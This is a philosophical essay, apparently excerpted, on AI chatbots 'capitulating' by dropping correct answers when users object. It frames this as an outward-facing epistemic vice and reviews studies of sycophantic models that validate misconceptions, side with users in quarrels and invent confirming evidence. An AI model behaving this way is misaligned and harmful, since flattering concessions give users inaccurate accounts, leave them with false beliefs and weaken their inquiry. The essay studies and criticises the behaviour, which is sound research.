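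Effect-based theories, or virtue reliabilism, count something as a virtue at least partly because it reliably produces epistemic goods such as true beliefs. This definition doesn't specify whose beliefs they must be. These theories resemble consequentialism in ethics, which typically values a benefit equally whoever receives it, so it would be odd for them to count only the beliefs of the person who has the virtue. Motive-based theories, or virtue responsibilism, focus on a motivation towards truth and knowledge. Harris imagines a scientist who works mainly so that future generations will know something. This scientist seems especially virtuous, even though other people will gain the knowledge. If caring about other people's knowledge can be a virtue, failing to care about it can be a vice.

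Harris allows that a trait with bad effects on other people's beliefs may also have to be fairly stable to be a vice, or that people may have to be responsible for it. His argument removes one reason for excluding capitulation, that the loss falls on the user, but it doesn't show that capitulation meets every other condition.

He also avoids the name "other-regarding vice" and calls these vices "outward-facing" instead. Some of them consist in a lack of regard for others, so "other-regarding" would be confusing. It also suggests attention to particular people, but someone who posts misinformation anonymously to spread confusion may have no particular person in mind.

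The point about regard fits capitulation a little awkwardly. The system's reply closely follows what the user wants to hear, so in one sense it shows plenty of regard for the user, but it lacks regard for what the user will go on to believe. The worry about particular people matters less here, because a capitulating reply always answers a particular person. "Other-regarding" is still a convenient name if it refers only to who is harmed.

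### An older use of the word

"Capitulation" already names a self-regarding vice. In *Two Emphases of Virtue and Vice Epistemology*, Le Morvan (2023) discusses Heather Battaly's account of intellectual perseverance, a disposition to overcome obstacles in pursuit of one's own intellectual goals. On Battaly's account, too much perseverance is recalcitrance and too little is capitulation. For example, a researcher capitulates by dropping an important project because an easier one looks more fun.

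Battaly's capitulators give up on their own inquiries, but in the dice case the inquiry belongs to the user and the system was only helping. Maura Priest, whom Le Morvan also discusses, offers a better comparison. She distinguishes "athlete-like" epistemic virtues, which are personal excellences, from "physician-like" ones, which serve other people. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold because the patient insists has failed in the physician-like way, even if the doctor is healthy.

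### What would the speaker have to believe and want?

Harris describes several vices that mainly damage other people's beliefs, and Baehr (2010) describes a more hostile one in *Epistemic Malevolence*. These vices differ in what they require of the speaker.

| Vice | Speaker's beliefs | Speaker's motives |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial ineffectiveness | True | May be good, but the speaker lacks the skill to get the truth across |
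| Dishonesty | At odds with what the speaker says, in the case of a lie | Not properly concerned that others believe the truth, and may want to mislead them |
| Communicative recklessness | True, false or unsettled | Lacks proper concern for what listeners will believe |
| Epistemic malevolence | That the knowledge is in some way good | Treats the knowledge as an enemy |

Both philosophers have human speakers in mind, so the first example is a human tutor who tells a pupil that the chance is 52%. The pupil says, "No, it's 4/6," and the tutor replies, "Sorry, you're right, it's 4/6."

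Malevolence is the easiest to rule out. Baehr defines it as opposition to the epistemic good "as such", whether the target is knowledge in general or a particular person's share of it. In one of his examples, from Frederick Douglass's autobiography, Sophia Auld began teaching the enslaved Douglass to read, but her husband stopped her. She later became so hostile to Douglass's learning that she would rush at him and snatch a newspaper from his hands. Baehr considers such hostility essential to malevolence, so even Descartes's demon, who fills people's minds with falsehoods, may not qualify if he does it only for amusement.

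The tutor shows no such hostility. Suppose the tutor had wrongly said 4/6 and the pupil had objected that it was 52%. A malevolent tutor would try to leave the pupil with the wrong number, but a capitulating tutor would agree at once and leave the pupil with the right one. Baehr suggests that many ordinary intellectual vices involve either no desire for knowledge or too little concern for it compared with other things, such as status. This describes someone who gives way to avoid an argument much better than hostility does.

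### Is it a failure to get the truth across?

Harris defines testimonial effectiveness as a competence for producing true beliefs in an audience through testimony, given that the speaker has the relevant true beliefs. This condition separates skill in telling people things from skill in finding them out. A brilliant mathematician may be ineffective because she mumbles, and a clear speaker may be effective despite having many false beliefs.

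Suppose 100 users each ask an AI system one question. System A initially answers 90 correctly but keeps only 70% of its correct answers when users object, while System B answers 80 correctly and keeps 95% of them. If every user objects without giving a reason and accepts the system's final answer, and no objection corrects a wrong answer, System A leaves 63 users with the right answer and System B leaves 76. System A is therefore worse for these users, even though it is more knowledgeable. Tests that begin with a model's correct answers and record how many the model keeps after an objection measure something close to testimonial effectiveness in Harris's sense.

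Harris's speakers can be ineffective because they are unclear, can't adapt to their audience, or show misleading signs of uncertainty. The last is close to capitulation. A tutor who knows that the answer is 52% but responds to the objection with "You may be right, I'm not certain" fits Harris's description well, but doesn't assert the falsehood. Harris is concerned with speakers who know the truth but fail to get others to believe it, while the tutor who says "it's 4/6" gives the pupil something false to believe.

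The failure also doesn't look like a lack of communication skill. The tutor stated the right answer clearly the first time, and might go on to explain the wrong one fluently. The pupil's disbelief alone would not have made the tutor ineffective either. Harris treats the transmission of true beliefs as something like a joint activity in which the audience can be at fault, as when students stare at their phones through an excellent lecture. If the tutor had stayed at 52% and explained it well, and the pupil had still left believing 4/6, the pupil would be mostly at fault.

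So testimonial ineffectiveness covers the milder cases, in which the speaker retreats into doubt. To include the dice case, we would have to extend the term to speakers who replace a truth with a falsehood. An effect-based theory could do that fairly easily, but the term would then cover more than a failure to pass something on.

### Dishonest or reckless?

According to Harris, epistemically honest people want others to have true beliefs, or at least want to avoid misleading them. He adds that dishonest people need not be malevolent, since many lies are only a means to another end. A tutor who still thinks the answer is 52% but says 4/6 to end an awkward moment is dishonest in this way.

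Another tutor might say the same words because the pupil's confidence has changed the tutor's mind. He isn't lying, since he now believes 4/6. His fault is closer to gullibility or underconfidence, and the pupil ends up with a false belief because the tutor formed one first. Harris thinks one person's epistemic vice usually harms another in this way. For example, a conspiracy theorist's arrogance may mislead his online community, but typically only after it has misled him.

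It is hard to say which tutor the chatbot resembles. It will very likely say 52% again in a new conversation, so the objection hasn't permanently changed what it is disposed to say. But something more like belief might change within the conversation. In the private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues, models also showed little sign of concealing a better answer to please the user. Dishonesty therefore seems a poor general description of capitulation, though it may fit some cases.

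Communicative recklessness avoids the problem. Harris calls a speaker communicatively reckless if they communicate without proper regard for the likely effects on other people's beliefs. Someone who passes on rumours can be reckless without meaning to mislead anyone. A social-media user can also be reckless by searching extremist forums for shocking posts and sharing them, with sincere condemnations, to gain followers. This user deceives nobody but doesn't care that some readers will find the posts persuasive.

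Both tutors can be called reckless, whatever exactly they believed, because they answer without proper concern for the effect on the pupil. The first cares more about avoiding an awkward moment than about what the pupil will believe. The second has changed his mind, but he passes on his new answer without redoing a calculation that takes a minute, although he knows the pupil is relying on him.

This seems the best fit of the four, with some reservations. Harris says that people who are entirely unaware of how their online activity affects others need not be showing a vice when they engage with misleading content. People are reckless when they know about the effect and are unmoved by it. A tutor knows that pupils tend to believe tutors. It is less clear whether anything in a chatbot corresponds to this knowledge, so we can say at most that its behaviour resembles recklessness.

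The Pander Score results show such a resemblance, since the models deferred more when the user needed the truth for a task. A speaker who properly cared about the listener's beliefs would presumably become more careful in those cases. The models may have deferred for another reason, such as treating the claim as part of the instructions, but the user's need for a true answer didn't make them more cautious.

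Recklessness also doesn't describe everyone who capitulates. The tutor with the bullying father, who can't bear to sound sure of anything, may care intensely about whether his pupils are right. He lacks the confidence to act on that concern, so his failing is closer to testimonial ineffectiveness, although, unlike Harris's hesitant speaker, he endorses the wrong answer. Capitulation may be a pattern of behaviour that several vices can produce.

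Harris lists other outward-facing traits that help to describe a good response. Communicatively patient teachers keep working with a struggling student, and communicatively creative ones look for a new explanation when the old one fails. Epistemically sensitive speakers adapt what they say to the audience's epistemic position. In the dice case, a tutor with these virtues might notice that the pupil is adding the probabilities and ask what the same method gives for seven rolls. A capitulating tutor changes the answer to suit the pupil instead of changing the explanation.

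### Are these really moral vices?

A natural objection is that dishonesty and recklessness are moral vices that happen to affect beliefs. Jarczewski (2024), who defends other-regarding intellectual virtues in *Generous Virtues*, explains the worry with a comparison. A philosophy department's policy on hiring and managing staff applies general rules for managing people and isn't part of philosophy. Perhaps intellectual generosity is likewise just generosity applied to knowledge, and a tutor's capitulation is just carelessness or cowardice applied to teaching.

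Julia Driver's distinction between moral and intellectual virtues supports the objection. In a passage that Jarczewski quotes, she says that moral virtues produce benefits to others, while intellectual virtues produce epistemic good for the agent. Her test of whether a trait systematically does good can still take into account the false beliefs that capitulation causes in users. But by her own classification, a trait that is bad because of what it does to other people looks more like a moral vice than an intellectual one.

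According to Jarczewski, Baehr in his later work rejects the view that intellectual virtues must aim at their possessor's own knowledge. But he takes concern for others to be distinctive of moral virtues, so intellectual virtues are a subset of moral virtues insofar as they can aim at other people's epistemic well-being. On this view, capitulation could be both an epistemic vice and a moral one.

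Defenders of other-regarding epistemic virtues can reply that a virtue is epistemic because of the kind of good it serves, whoever receives it. Temperance gives this reply some support. It is a moral virtue that mainly benefits its possessor, so the distinction between moral and epistemic virtues can't simply match the distinction between benefiting others and benefiting oneself. But a critic could accept that some moral virtues are self-regarding and still insist that all other-regarding virtues are moral.

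Le Morvan argues that a trait that helps other people know things can be both epistemic and moral, because knowledge is part of a person's overall well-being. Harris leaves open whether the moral and epistemic virtues of honesty are distinct. The objection is strongest if we assume that every virtue must be either epistemic or moral, not both. *The Normative Complexity of Virtues* (2023) calls a related assumption the standard view, on which the distinction between the moral and the epistemic comes before the distinction between any two virtues.

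If the overlap view is right, moral and epistemic assessments should sometimes differ, and they seem to. Suppose a pupil has just had terrible news, and the tutor kindly leaves the answer 4/6 uncorrected for the afternoon. We might admire this morally and still say that, as teaching, it left the pupil with a false belief. A swindler, on the other hand, might teach his victims probability patiently and accurately so that they will trust him with their savings. His teaching does them epistemic good even though his motives are morally terrible.

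The comparison with managing staff also seems to fail for capitulation. Someone could run a philosophy department's payroll without knowing any philosophy, but to avoid capitulating, a tutor must be able to tell a reason from a bare objection and judge how much confidence the evidence supports. A morally decent tutor who lacks these epistemic abilities will still mislead pupils, so the fault is partly epistemic even if it is also moral. This supports calling capitulation an epistemic vice, though it leaves open whether the moral part is more serious.

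### Does a vice have to be bad for its possessor?

Even if the label is acceptable, the theories behind it may not be ready for it. Jarczewski and Riggs (2025), in *Socializing Virtue Epistemology*, argue that philosophers who add social traits to the list of virtues often overlook how individualistic their background theories are. They distinguish three assumptions:

- Subject individualism holds that individuals, and not groups, have virtues.
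- Trait individualism holds that people achieve epistemic success through their own faculties or traits.
- Value individualism holds that the value of this success goes to the person who achieves it.

Other-regarding traits conflict with value individualism, but effect-based theories can remove the conflict fairly easily. They typically explain a virtue's value by the epistemic goods it helps someone acquire, maintain or transmit, and they can add that these goods may belong to anyone.

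Motive-based theories find it harder to explain why benefiting other people makes a trait valuable. On the common Aristotelian version, a trait is valuable because it contributes to its possessor's own flourishing, so a benefit to someone else needs further explanation. Jarczewski and Riggs outline several possibilities without endorsing any. A person's capacity to inquire may depend so deeply on other people that what is good for them is partly good for that person too. Sharing knowledge may simply be part of being an excellent human being. Or people who share what they know may end up with better-informed neighbours, who then become better sources.

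Harris is more optimistic about motive-based theories, partly because he asks what virtuous people care about, and it seems clear that they can care about other people's knowledge. Jarczewski and Riggs ask instead what makes that concern valuable. The problem they raise is real for the Aristotelian version, but they acknowledge that Zagzebski herself prefers to explain the value of virtue by the intrinsic value of good motivations. If concern for other people's knowledge is good in itself, it doesn't have to benefit the person who has it, and Harris's simpler argument works.

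None of the Aristotelian repairs helps much with a chatbot. They depend on human nature or on what the possessor gains from belonging to a community, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has a flourishing life or gains anything when the user learns the odds. A theory of this kind could explain what is wrong with a tutor who capitulates, but it could explain almost nothing about what is wrong with a chatbot that gives the same reply. An effect-based theory avoids this problem because it can count the user's false belief directly.

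### Blaming the listener

The choice of label also affects how we divide the blame. If epistemic vices harm only the beliefs of the people who have them, the obvious epistemic vice in the dice case is the user's gullibility in accepting a sudden reversal. Recognizing vices that harm other people's beliefs lets us attribute some of the damage to the speaker's traits too.

But listeners also influence the quality of what speakers tell them. Harris, in *Social virtue epistemology and epistemic exactingness* (2025), introduces the virtue of insisting that others give you good evidence. His example of someone who lacks it is Mark, who keeps returning to a mechanic who lies to him. Mark's friends tell him about the lies, but he never confronts the mechanic. His repeat business rewards the dishonesty and makes the mechanic more likely to lie to other customers. Harris calls this fault epistemic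 leniency. People can also be too demanding, like the pedant who interrupts a story to correct small details and misses the point.

Users who prefer a chatbot because it agrees with them are lenient in a similar way. They also resemble another of Harris's examples, the chief executive who surrounds himself with yes-men. If developers train systems on users' approval, these users may make the system worse for everyone, as Mark does with the mechanic. This doesn't excuse the yes-men or the mechanic, and Harris warns against blaming people who lack the power to change how others speak to them. One employee may be unable to make a dishonest colleague tell the truth, and one voter can't do much about a lying politician, although a large group might. A single user has similarly little influence over how a company trains its chatbot.

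Capitulation can also frustrate users who try to hold a system to a higher standard. Mark's mechanic might become more honest if Mark challenged him, because he would have something to lose, but a capitulating system can become less accurate when challenged. Even a bare "Are you sure?" may lead it to drop a correct answer. Asking for the calculation again would be safer, since the user could then check the working instead of relying only on whether the system agrees.

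## How does capitulation damage the user's inquiry?

Suppose the user in the dice case already believed the probability was 4/6 before asking. The system tells them 52%, they object, it apologizes, and they leave still believing 4/6. The system has harmed them even though their belief hasn't changed, because its first answer gave them good evidence that they were wrong and its concession took that evidence away.

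### What a concession is worth

Suppose the user starts out thinking that 4/6 is 60% likely to be right. They consult an adviser who works out the problem independently and would endorse 4/6 with probability 0.9 if it were right and 0.2 if it were wrong. The calculation is easiest in odds, which start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5.

The adviser answers 52%. An adviser like this would reject 4/6 with probability 0.1 if it were right and 0.8 if it were wrong, so by Bayes' rule the user should multiply the odds by 0.1/0.8:

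1.5 × (0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.19, a credence of about 0.16

The user should now think that 4/6 is probably wrong. Instead they object, and the adviser concedes. If the adviser would have conceded whether 4/6 was right or wrong, the concession multiplies the odds by 1, and the user's credence that 4/6 is right should stay at 0.16.

But the user may not know that. When an accountant says "Sorry, I looked at that again and you're right," people normally forget the first opinion and keep the second. A user who does the same here treats the concession as a considered verdict that replaces the first one:

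1.5 × (0.9 / 0.2) = 6.75, a credence of about 0.87

They would have reached the same figure if the adviser had agreed from the start. A more cautious user might count both verdicts, as if two independent advisers had given them. The odds are then 1.5 × (0.1 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.2), or about 0.84, for a credence of 0.46. That is still nearly three times what the evidence supports.

Real systems don't concede every time, but a changed answer may deserve even less trust than the example suggests. The models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* were about three times as likely to drop a right answer after an objection as to correct a wrong one. If such a model is initially right on half the questions, it loses about three right answers for each one it gains. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong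 ones.

The user's credence also affects what they do next. At 0.16, they have a reason to ask why adding the probabilities doesn't work, which could lead them to the case of seven rolls. They have little reason to ask anything if their credence is 0.87. So capitulation can end an inquiry early as well as give it the wrong result.

### Misleading and deprivation

Now imagine a second user, who knows that an adviser always agrees with what people tell it. When it endorses 4/6, this user stays at 0.6. The agreement hasn't misled them, but they asked in order to learn something and learned nothing. Misleading users and depriving them of information are different harms, and a system can do either without the other.

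This deprivation can leave the user more likely to be wrong. If the second user relies on their own judgement, they have a 40% chance of being wrong about 4/6, and an adviser that always agrees doesn't change that. Following an honest adviser of the kind described above would reduce the chance to 14%, because they would go wrong only when it endorsed a wrong answer (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08) or rejected a right one (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06).

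Capitulation usually deprives the user of less than that, because the system's first answer was honest. A user who knows that the system answers honestly and then gives way to any objection can keep the first answer, ignore the concession and leave their credence in 4/6 at 0.16. But they lose a second check of the problem. Suppose a better system would rework the problem after the objection and end on 4/6 with probability 0.9 if 4/6 were right and 0.1 if it were wrong. The user's credence would fall to about 0.02 if that system kept its first answer and rise to about 0.63 if it switched to 4/6. The capitulating system would concede whether or not 4/6 were right, so its reply gives the user no reason to move from 0.16.

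Misleading the user is usually worse than depriving them, because a deprived user at least knows to ask someone else or do the calculation, while a misled user thinks the matter is settled. But deprivation can be just as bad for someone who has no one else to ask.

Most users probably fall between these two. They suspect that chatbots are agreeable but don't know whether this concession was automatic. Suppose a user thinks the system is equally likely to give way to everyone or to rework problems in the way just described. After a concession, they should move from 0.16 to about 0.24. That is reasonable given what they know, but if the system does give way to everyone, the concession has still misled them a little.

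In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when small errors like this accumulate. Their user is an ideal Bayesian who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. With probability π, the chatbot picks the evidence that would most strengthen that opinion, and may invent it. Otherwise, it reports a true piece of evidence chosen at random.

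They ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It became significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half the conversations. A chatbot that reported only true evidence, but chose which truths to mention, did less damage, but still some.

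Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer both how sycophantic it is and what is true. This user formed confident false beliefs less often, but the problem didn't go away. So a general warning that chatbots can be sycophantic reduces the misleading without removing it. Chandra and colleagues compare this result with a known puzzle in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. If the user knew that every reply was sycophantic and possibly invented, the replies would carry no information, and the user would be deprived of information but not misled. The simulated chatbot never takes back an answer, so this result is about agreement in general rather than capitulation in particular.

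### Confirming examples and false confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how a chatbot can create false confidence using only true examples. The argument starts with a user who has seen data d₀ and has credence p(h | d₀) in each hypothesis h. The user picks a hypothesis h*, with probability equal to their credence in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and replies with an example from the process that produces the data. As these examples accumulate, the user's beliefs converge on the truth, if the truth is among the hypotheses they consider.

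A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example, d₁, from p(d | h*), the examples we would expect to see if the user were right. The user takes d₁ for independent evidence and updates in the normal way. Batista and Griffiths average the result over all the hypotheses that users might state and all the examples that the chatbot might then send:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, the users believe what they believed before. Across all users, the chatbot's examples are distributed as the users already expected, so the examples provide no new information about the world.

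Individual users do change their minds, though. Suppose 100 users all give 70% credence to hypothesis A and 30% to hypothesis B, and 70 of them state A while 30 state B. A certain kind of example is 80% likely to come up if A is true and 20% likely if B is. The chatbot picks examples as if each user's stated hypothesis were true, so it sends this kind to 56 of the A users and 6 of the B users. Those 62 become 90% confident of A, and the other 38 drop to 37%. The average is still 70%. But if users keep stating hypotheses in proportion to their credence for many rounds, about 70 of them will end up almost certain of A and about 30 almost certain of B, whichever is true. This can happen even if no user is biased or wants to be right, as long as they mistake the chatbot's examples for a fair sample.

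To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a classic puzzle by psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them. The real rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can't distinguish them, while 2-8-14 fits only the real one. Over three rounds, 557 people recruited online stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right and received a new sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

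| Chatbot | What it sent | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even-number sequences chosen without regard to the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Whatever it chose, with instructions to validate the participant | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Whatever it chose, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

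Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. Even among people who never found the rule, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points, while the disconfirming one lowered it by 15.8.

The results on confidence are stronger than the results on discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one. The difference was in that direction but not statistically significant. The largest gap, between the default and random chatbots, came from a comparison they hadn't planned. More people also dropped out of the random version, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming version.

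Somewhat surprisingly, random sequences helped more than sequences chosen to break the participant's guess. Perhaps 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still suggests a regular increase, so people only moved to a slightly different wrong rule. Most people failed to find the rule even with random sequences, but they benefited from the fair sample because they knew they hadn't found it.

These chatbots selected evidence and never had to give up an answer under pressure, so the experiment doesn't measure capitulation. Its closest parallel in the dice case would be a system that agrees to 4/6 and illustrates the user's method with a single roll. Adding gives the correct answer for one roll, 1/6, but this doesn't test the method. Seven rolls would expose the mistake, because adding gives 7/6, and a probability can't exceed 1. A capitulating system does better in one respect, because it has already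 shown the user the correct answer of 52%. In both cases, the user's own opinion produces the apparent evidence for it.

### Feeling right about a quarrel

Other experiments on people concern personal conflicts, where there is no calculation to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared eleven AI models with people. When asked for general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

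Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants who received supportive replies rated themselves more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

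All of these figures compare supportive replies with critical ones. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because they found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much the supportive replies raised people's confidence and how much the critical ones lowered it, so the 62% doesn't measure how much flattery inflates a person's opinion of their own conduct. This may not matter much for what users lose, since a user who would have reconsidered after some criticism has lost something either way.

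Participants also rated the replies that supported them 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the system more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. So a user's satisfaction is a poor sign of whether the conversation helped them.

Sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, and people often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". The example with the adviser roughly predicts this, since an adviser's agreement should move people a lot if they think it judges independently and not at all if they think it agrees with everyone. But telling participants that the reply came from an AI system made them trust it less without weakening its effect on their judgement, which the example doesn't predict.

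In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal effect on users but questioned the human baselines. Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert advice may not reflect how people respond to one another in ordinary life, where people are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

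Cheng and colleagues replied to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the system to play. They had used judgements from people with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI systems as neutral outsiders. Their results also held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead. They left open whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

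Meng's objection seems reasonable, but it mainly affects the claim that AI systems are more sycophantic than people. It barely affects the three experiments, which compare two kinds of reply and don't depend on how often a friend would give either. If friends flatter us too, a flattering chatbot may be no worse than a friend, but its users still end up less willing to apologise.

The supportive replies in these experiments agreed with the user from the start, so they also show the effects of agreement in general. A chatbot that first criticised the user and then backed down might have a weaker effect, because the user would have heard the criticism, or a stronger one, because the user would seem to have won the argument.

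### Solving problems with an agreeable assistant

Problem-solving tasks come closer to the dice case because they have right and wrong answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to debug two programs, each containing four planted conceptual errors. In one program, for instance, one class of data outnumbered the other ten to one, so a model could be right about 91% of the time by always guessing the common class.

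Each student worked on two programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. For both chatbots, a separate model inferred the student's misconceptions from their messages. The highly sycophantic chatbot then validated those misconceptions, while the less sycophantic one corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when the student had made no mistake.

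With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and did significantly worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. The sample is small, and the students were novices, who have the most misconceptions to validate. But the study shows sycophancy harming the process of inquiry as well as its result, since students spent more time on the wrong ideas.

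The chatbot in that study agreed with a mistake when it first heard it. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested something closer to capitulation in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They made four assistants from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. They told an "objective" assistant to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, and a "hard-sycophantic" one to move towards the user's view when the user pushed back. The other two were a milder sycophantic assistant and one with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective assistant's accuracy was 81.9%, the uninstructed one's was 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic one's was 8.7%.

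Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the assistants. The assistants didn't differ significantly in how often participants changed their opinions. Participants who used the objective assistant were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the uninstructed one. Participants also found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two emails, and the quality of the final drafts didn't differ significantly between assistants.

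These are the most relevant user studies on capitulation, and they found no clear harm to users' opinions or writing. However, neither task tested whether users came away with a false belief. The question of a four-day week has no correct answer for the assistant to abandon, and someone can write a decent complaint about noisy neighbours with very little help. With about 50 people per assistant, the studies could also have missed moderate effects. The instructions changed the assistants' tone and willingness to criticise as well as their response to pushback, so even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to capitulation alone. The dice case calls for a study in which an assistant that is right either stands firm or gives way when real users object, and the users are then asked what they believe.

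Such a study would also need to measure how much it helps users when the model stands firm. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants read a model's responses to false statements and then rated the statements. English and German speakers rated them as inaccurate just under 29% of the time when the model disagreed only indirectly, and 47% and 44% of the time, respectively, when it explicitly refuted them. Chinese speakers didn't show this pattern. On information-seeking questions, the responses averaged almost 47 lines, of which two or three expressed disagreement.

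So more than half of the ratings still failed to mark a false statement as inaccurate after an explicit refutation. This limits the damage we can blame on capitulation, because some users would have kept their mistake anyway. In the earlier example of 100 disputes with ordinary users, giving way left 60 more false conclusions than standing firm, assuming a firm answer always persuades. If it persuades 47% of users, the difference falls to about 28. This estimate is rough because the participants weren't arguing with the model, and some may have doubted the statements already. But it does suggest that a model that keeps the right answer also has to make it easy for the user to find in the reply.

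### Worse conclusions or worse inquirers?

Capitulation could do more lasting damage if it made people worse at inquiry. In *Epistemic Corruption and Education*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd (2019) calls an educational system epistemically corrupting to the extent that it tends to create conditions in which the people it shapes develop and exercise epistemic vices. Kidd is writing about schools and universities, so applying his concept to a chatbot extends it.

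A system can corrupt people without anyone intending it to. Kidd's example is Ludwig Wittgenstein, who valued independent thinking but was so charismatic that many of his Cambridge students became servile imitators, which distressed him. A system can also be corrupting without affecting everyone, since some students notice its influence and resist. Both points would apply to chatbots, since their developers presumably don't want to make anyone dogmatic and their users differ a great deal.

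Kidd distinguishes active corruption, which encourages or rewards vices, from passive corruption, which fails to give people the conditions they need to develop virtues. One of his historical sources, Mary Wollstonecraft, complained in 1792 that social custom protected women from being contradicted in company. On Kidd's reading, she thought people need reasoned disagreement to develop intellectual virtues, so the custom harmed women while seeming polite. A capitulating chatbot protects all its users from contradiction in a similar way. Someone who can win any argument with it by saying "No, it's 4/6" gets no practice in defending a view, which would be passive corruption. It would be active corruption if winning easily also taught them that they don't need reasons.

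Kidd thinks a charge of corruption should identify who is corrupting whom, which vices develop, what conditions produce them and what could change. He criticises Duncan Pritchard's worry that technology weakens students' intellectual character for not naming a particular vice. For capitulation, the most plausible vice seems to be dogmatism. Regular users would develop it because their unsupported objections keep succeeding, and the remedy would be a system that responds to a bare objection by asking for a reason. Kidd also discusses John Locke's catalogue of bad intellectual habits, which includes "resignation", a disposition to submit to the last opinion one has met. The chatbot fits that description fairly well, but its users would probably develop a habit closer to the opposite.

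The effect may also vary from person to person. Kidd points out that encouraging confidence can help students who have too little of it and make others arrogant. A timid user might benefit from learning that they can challenge an authority, as long as they don't conclude that every challenge should succeed. Other users might notice the chatbot giving way on a subject they know well and become more careful. In the research that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy trusted the chatbot less, while others accepted the sycophancy or even liked it.

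We don't yet have good evidence that capitulation corrupts people in Kidd's sense. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can undermine people's "capacity for self-correction", but their experiments measured how people judged one quarrel after one exchange. Batista and Griffiths's task took the typical participant only about five minutes. The students in Bo and colleagues' study inquired badly with the sycophantic chatbot but better with the other one. The chatbot seems to have affected how they worked on that occasion, and there is no sign that it changed how they think.

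Longer studies measure other things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot held twelve conversations over three weeks. This design could detect a lasting change in how people inquire, but the study mostly measured social outcomes, such as whether people came to prefer AI to humans for personal advice.

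*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) is closer in subject. It reports a three-wave survey of people who used AI for problem-solving. The share who felt confident about checking solutions to difficult problems rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. But the survey concerns AI use in general, and a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean a drop in ability. Some of these people may have learned how hard it is to check an AI system's work.

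Researchers can find evidence for claims of corruption. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (Kidd, Chubb and Forstenzer, 2021) used interviews with British and Australian academics to support the charge that a policy of rewarding research for its impact was corrupting. For chatbots, an experiment would be better. Researchers could give people either a capitulating assistant or one that changes its answer only for a reason. After several months, the participants would attempt Wason's puzzle without any assistant, choosing which sequences to test. If users of the capitulating assistant proposed fewer sequences that could prove their own guess wrong, that would be evidence that it had made them worse inquirers.

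## What does a speaker owe a listener who relies on what they say?

A user who hears 52%, objects, and then hears the system take it back may feel let down even if no bet depends on the answer. At least three duties might support the complaint:

- The duty to have grounds: speakers should assert only what they have adequate grounds for.
- The duty to correct: speakers should point out a listener's mistake when they know of it.
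- The duty to stand by an answer: speakers shouldn't withdraw a sound assertion without a reason.

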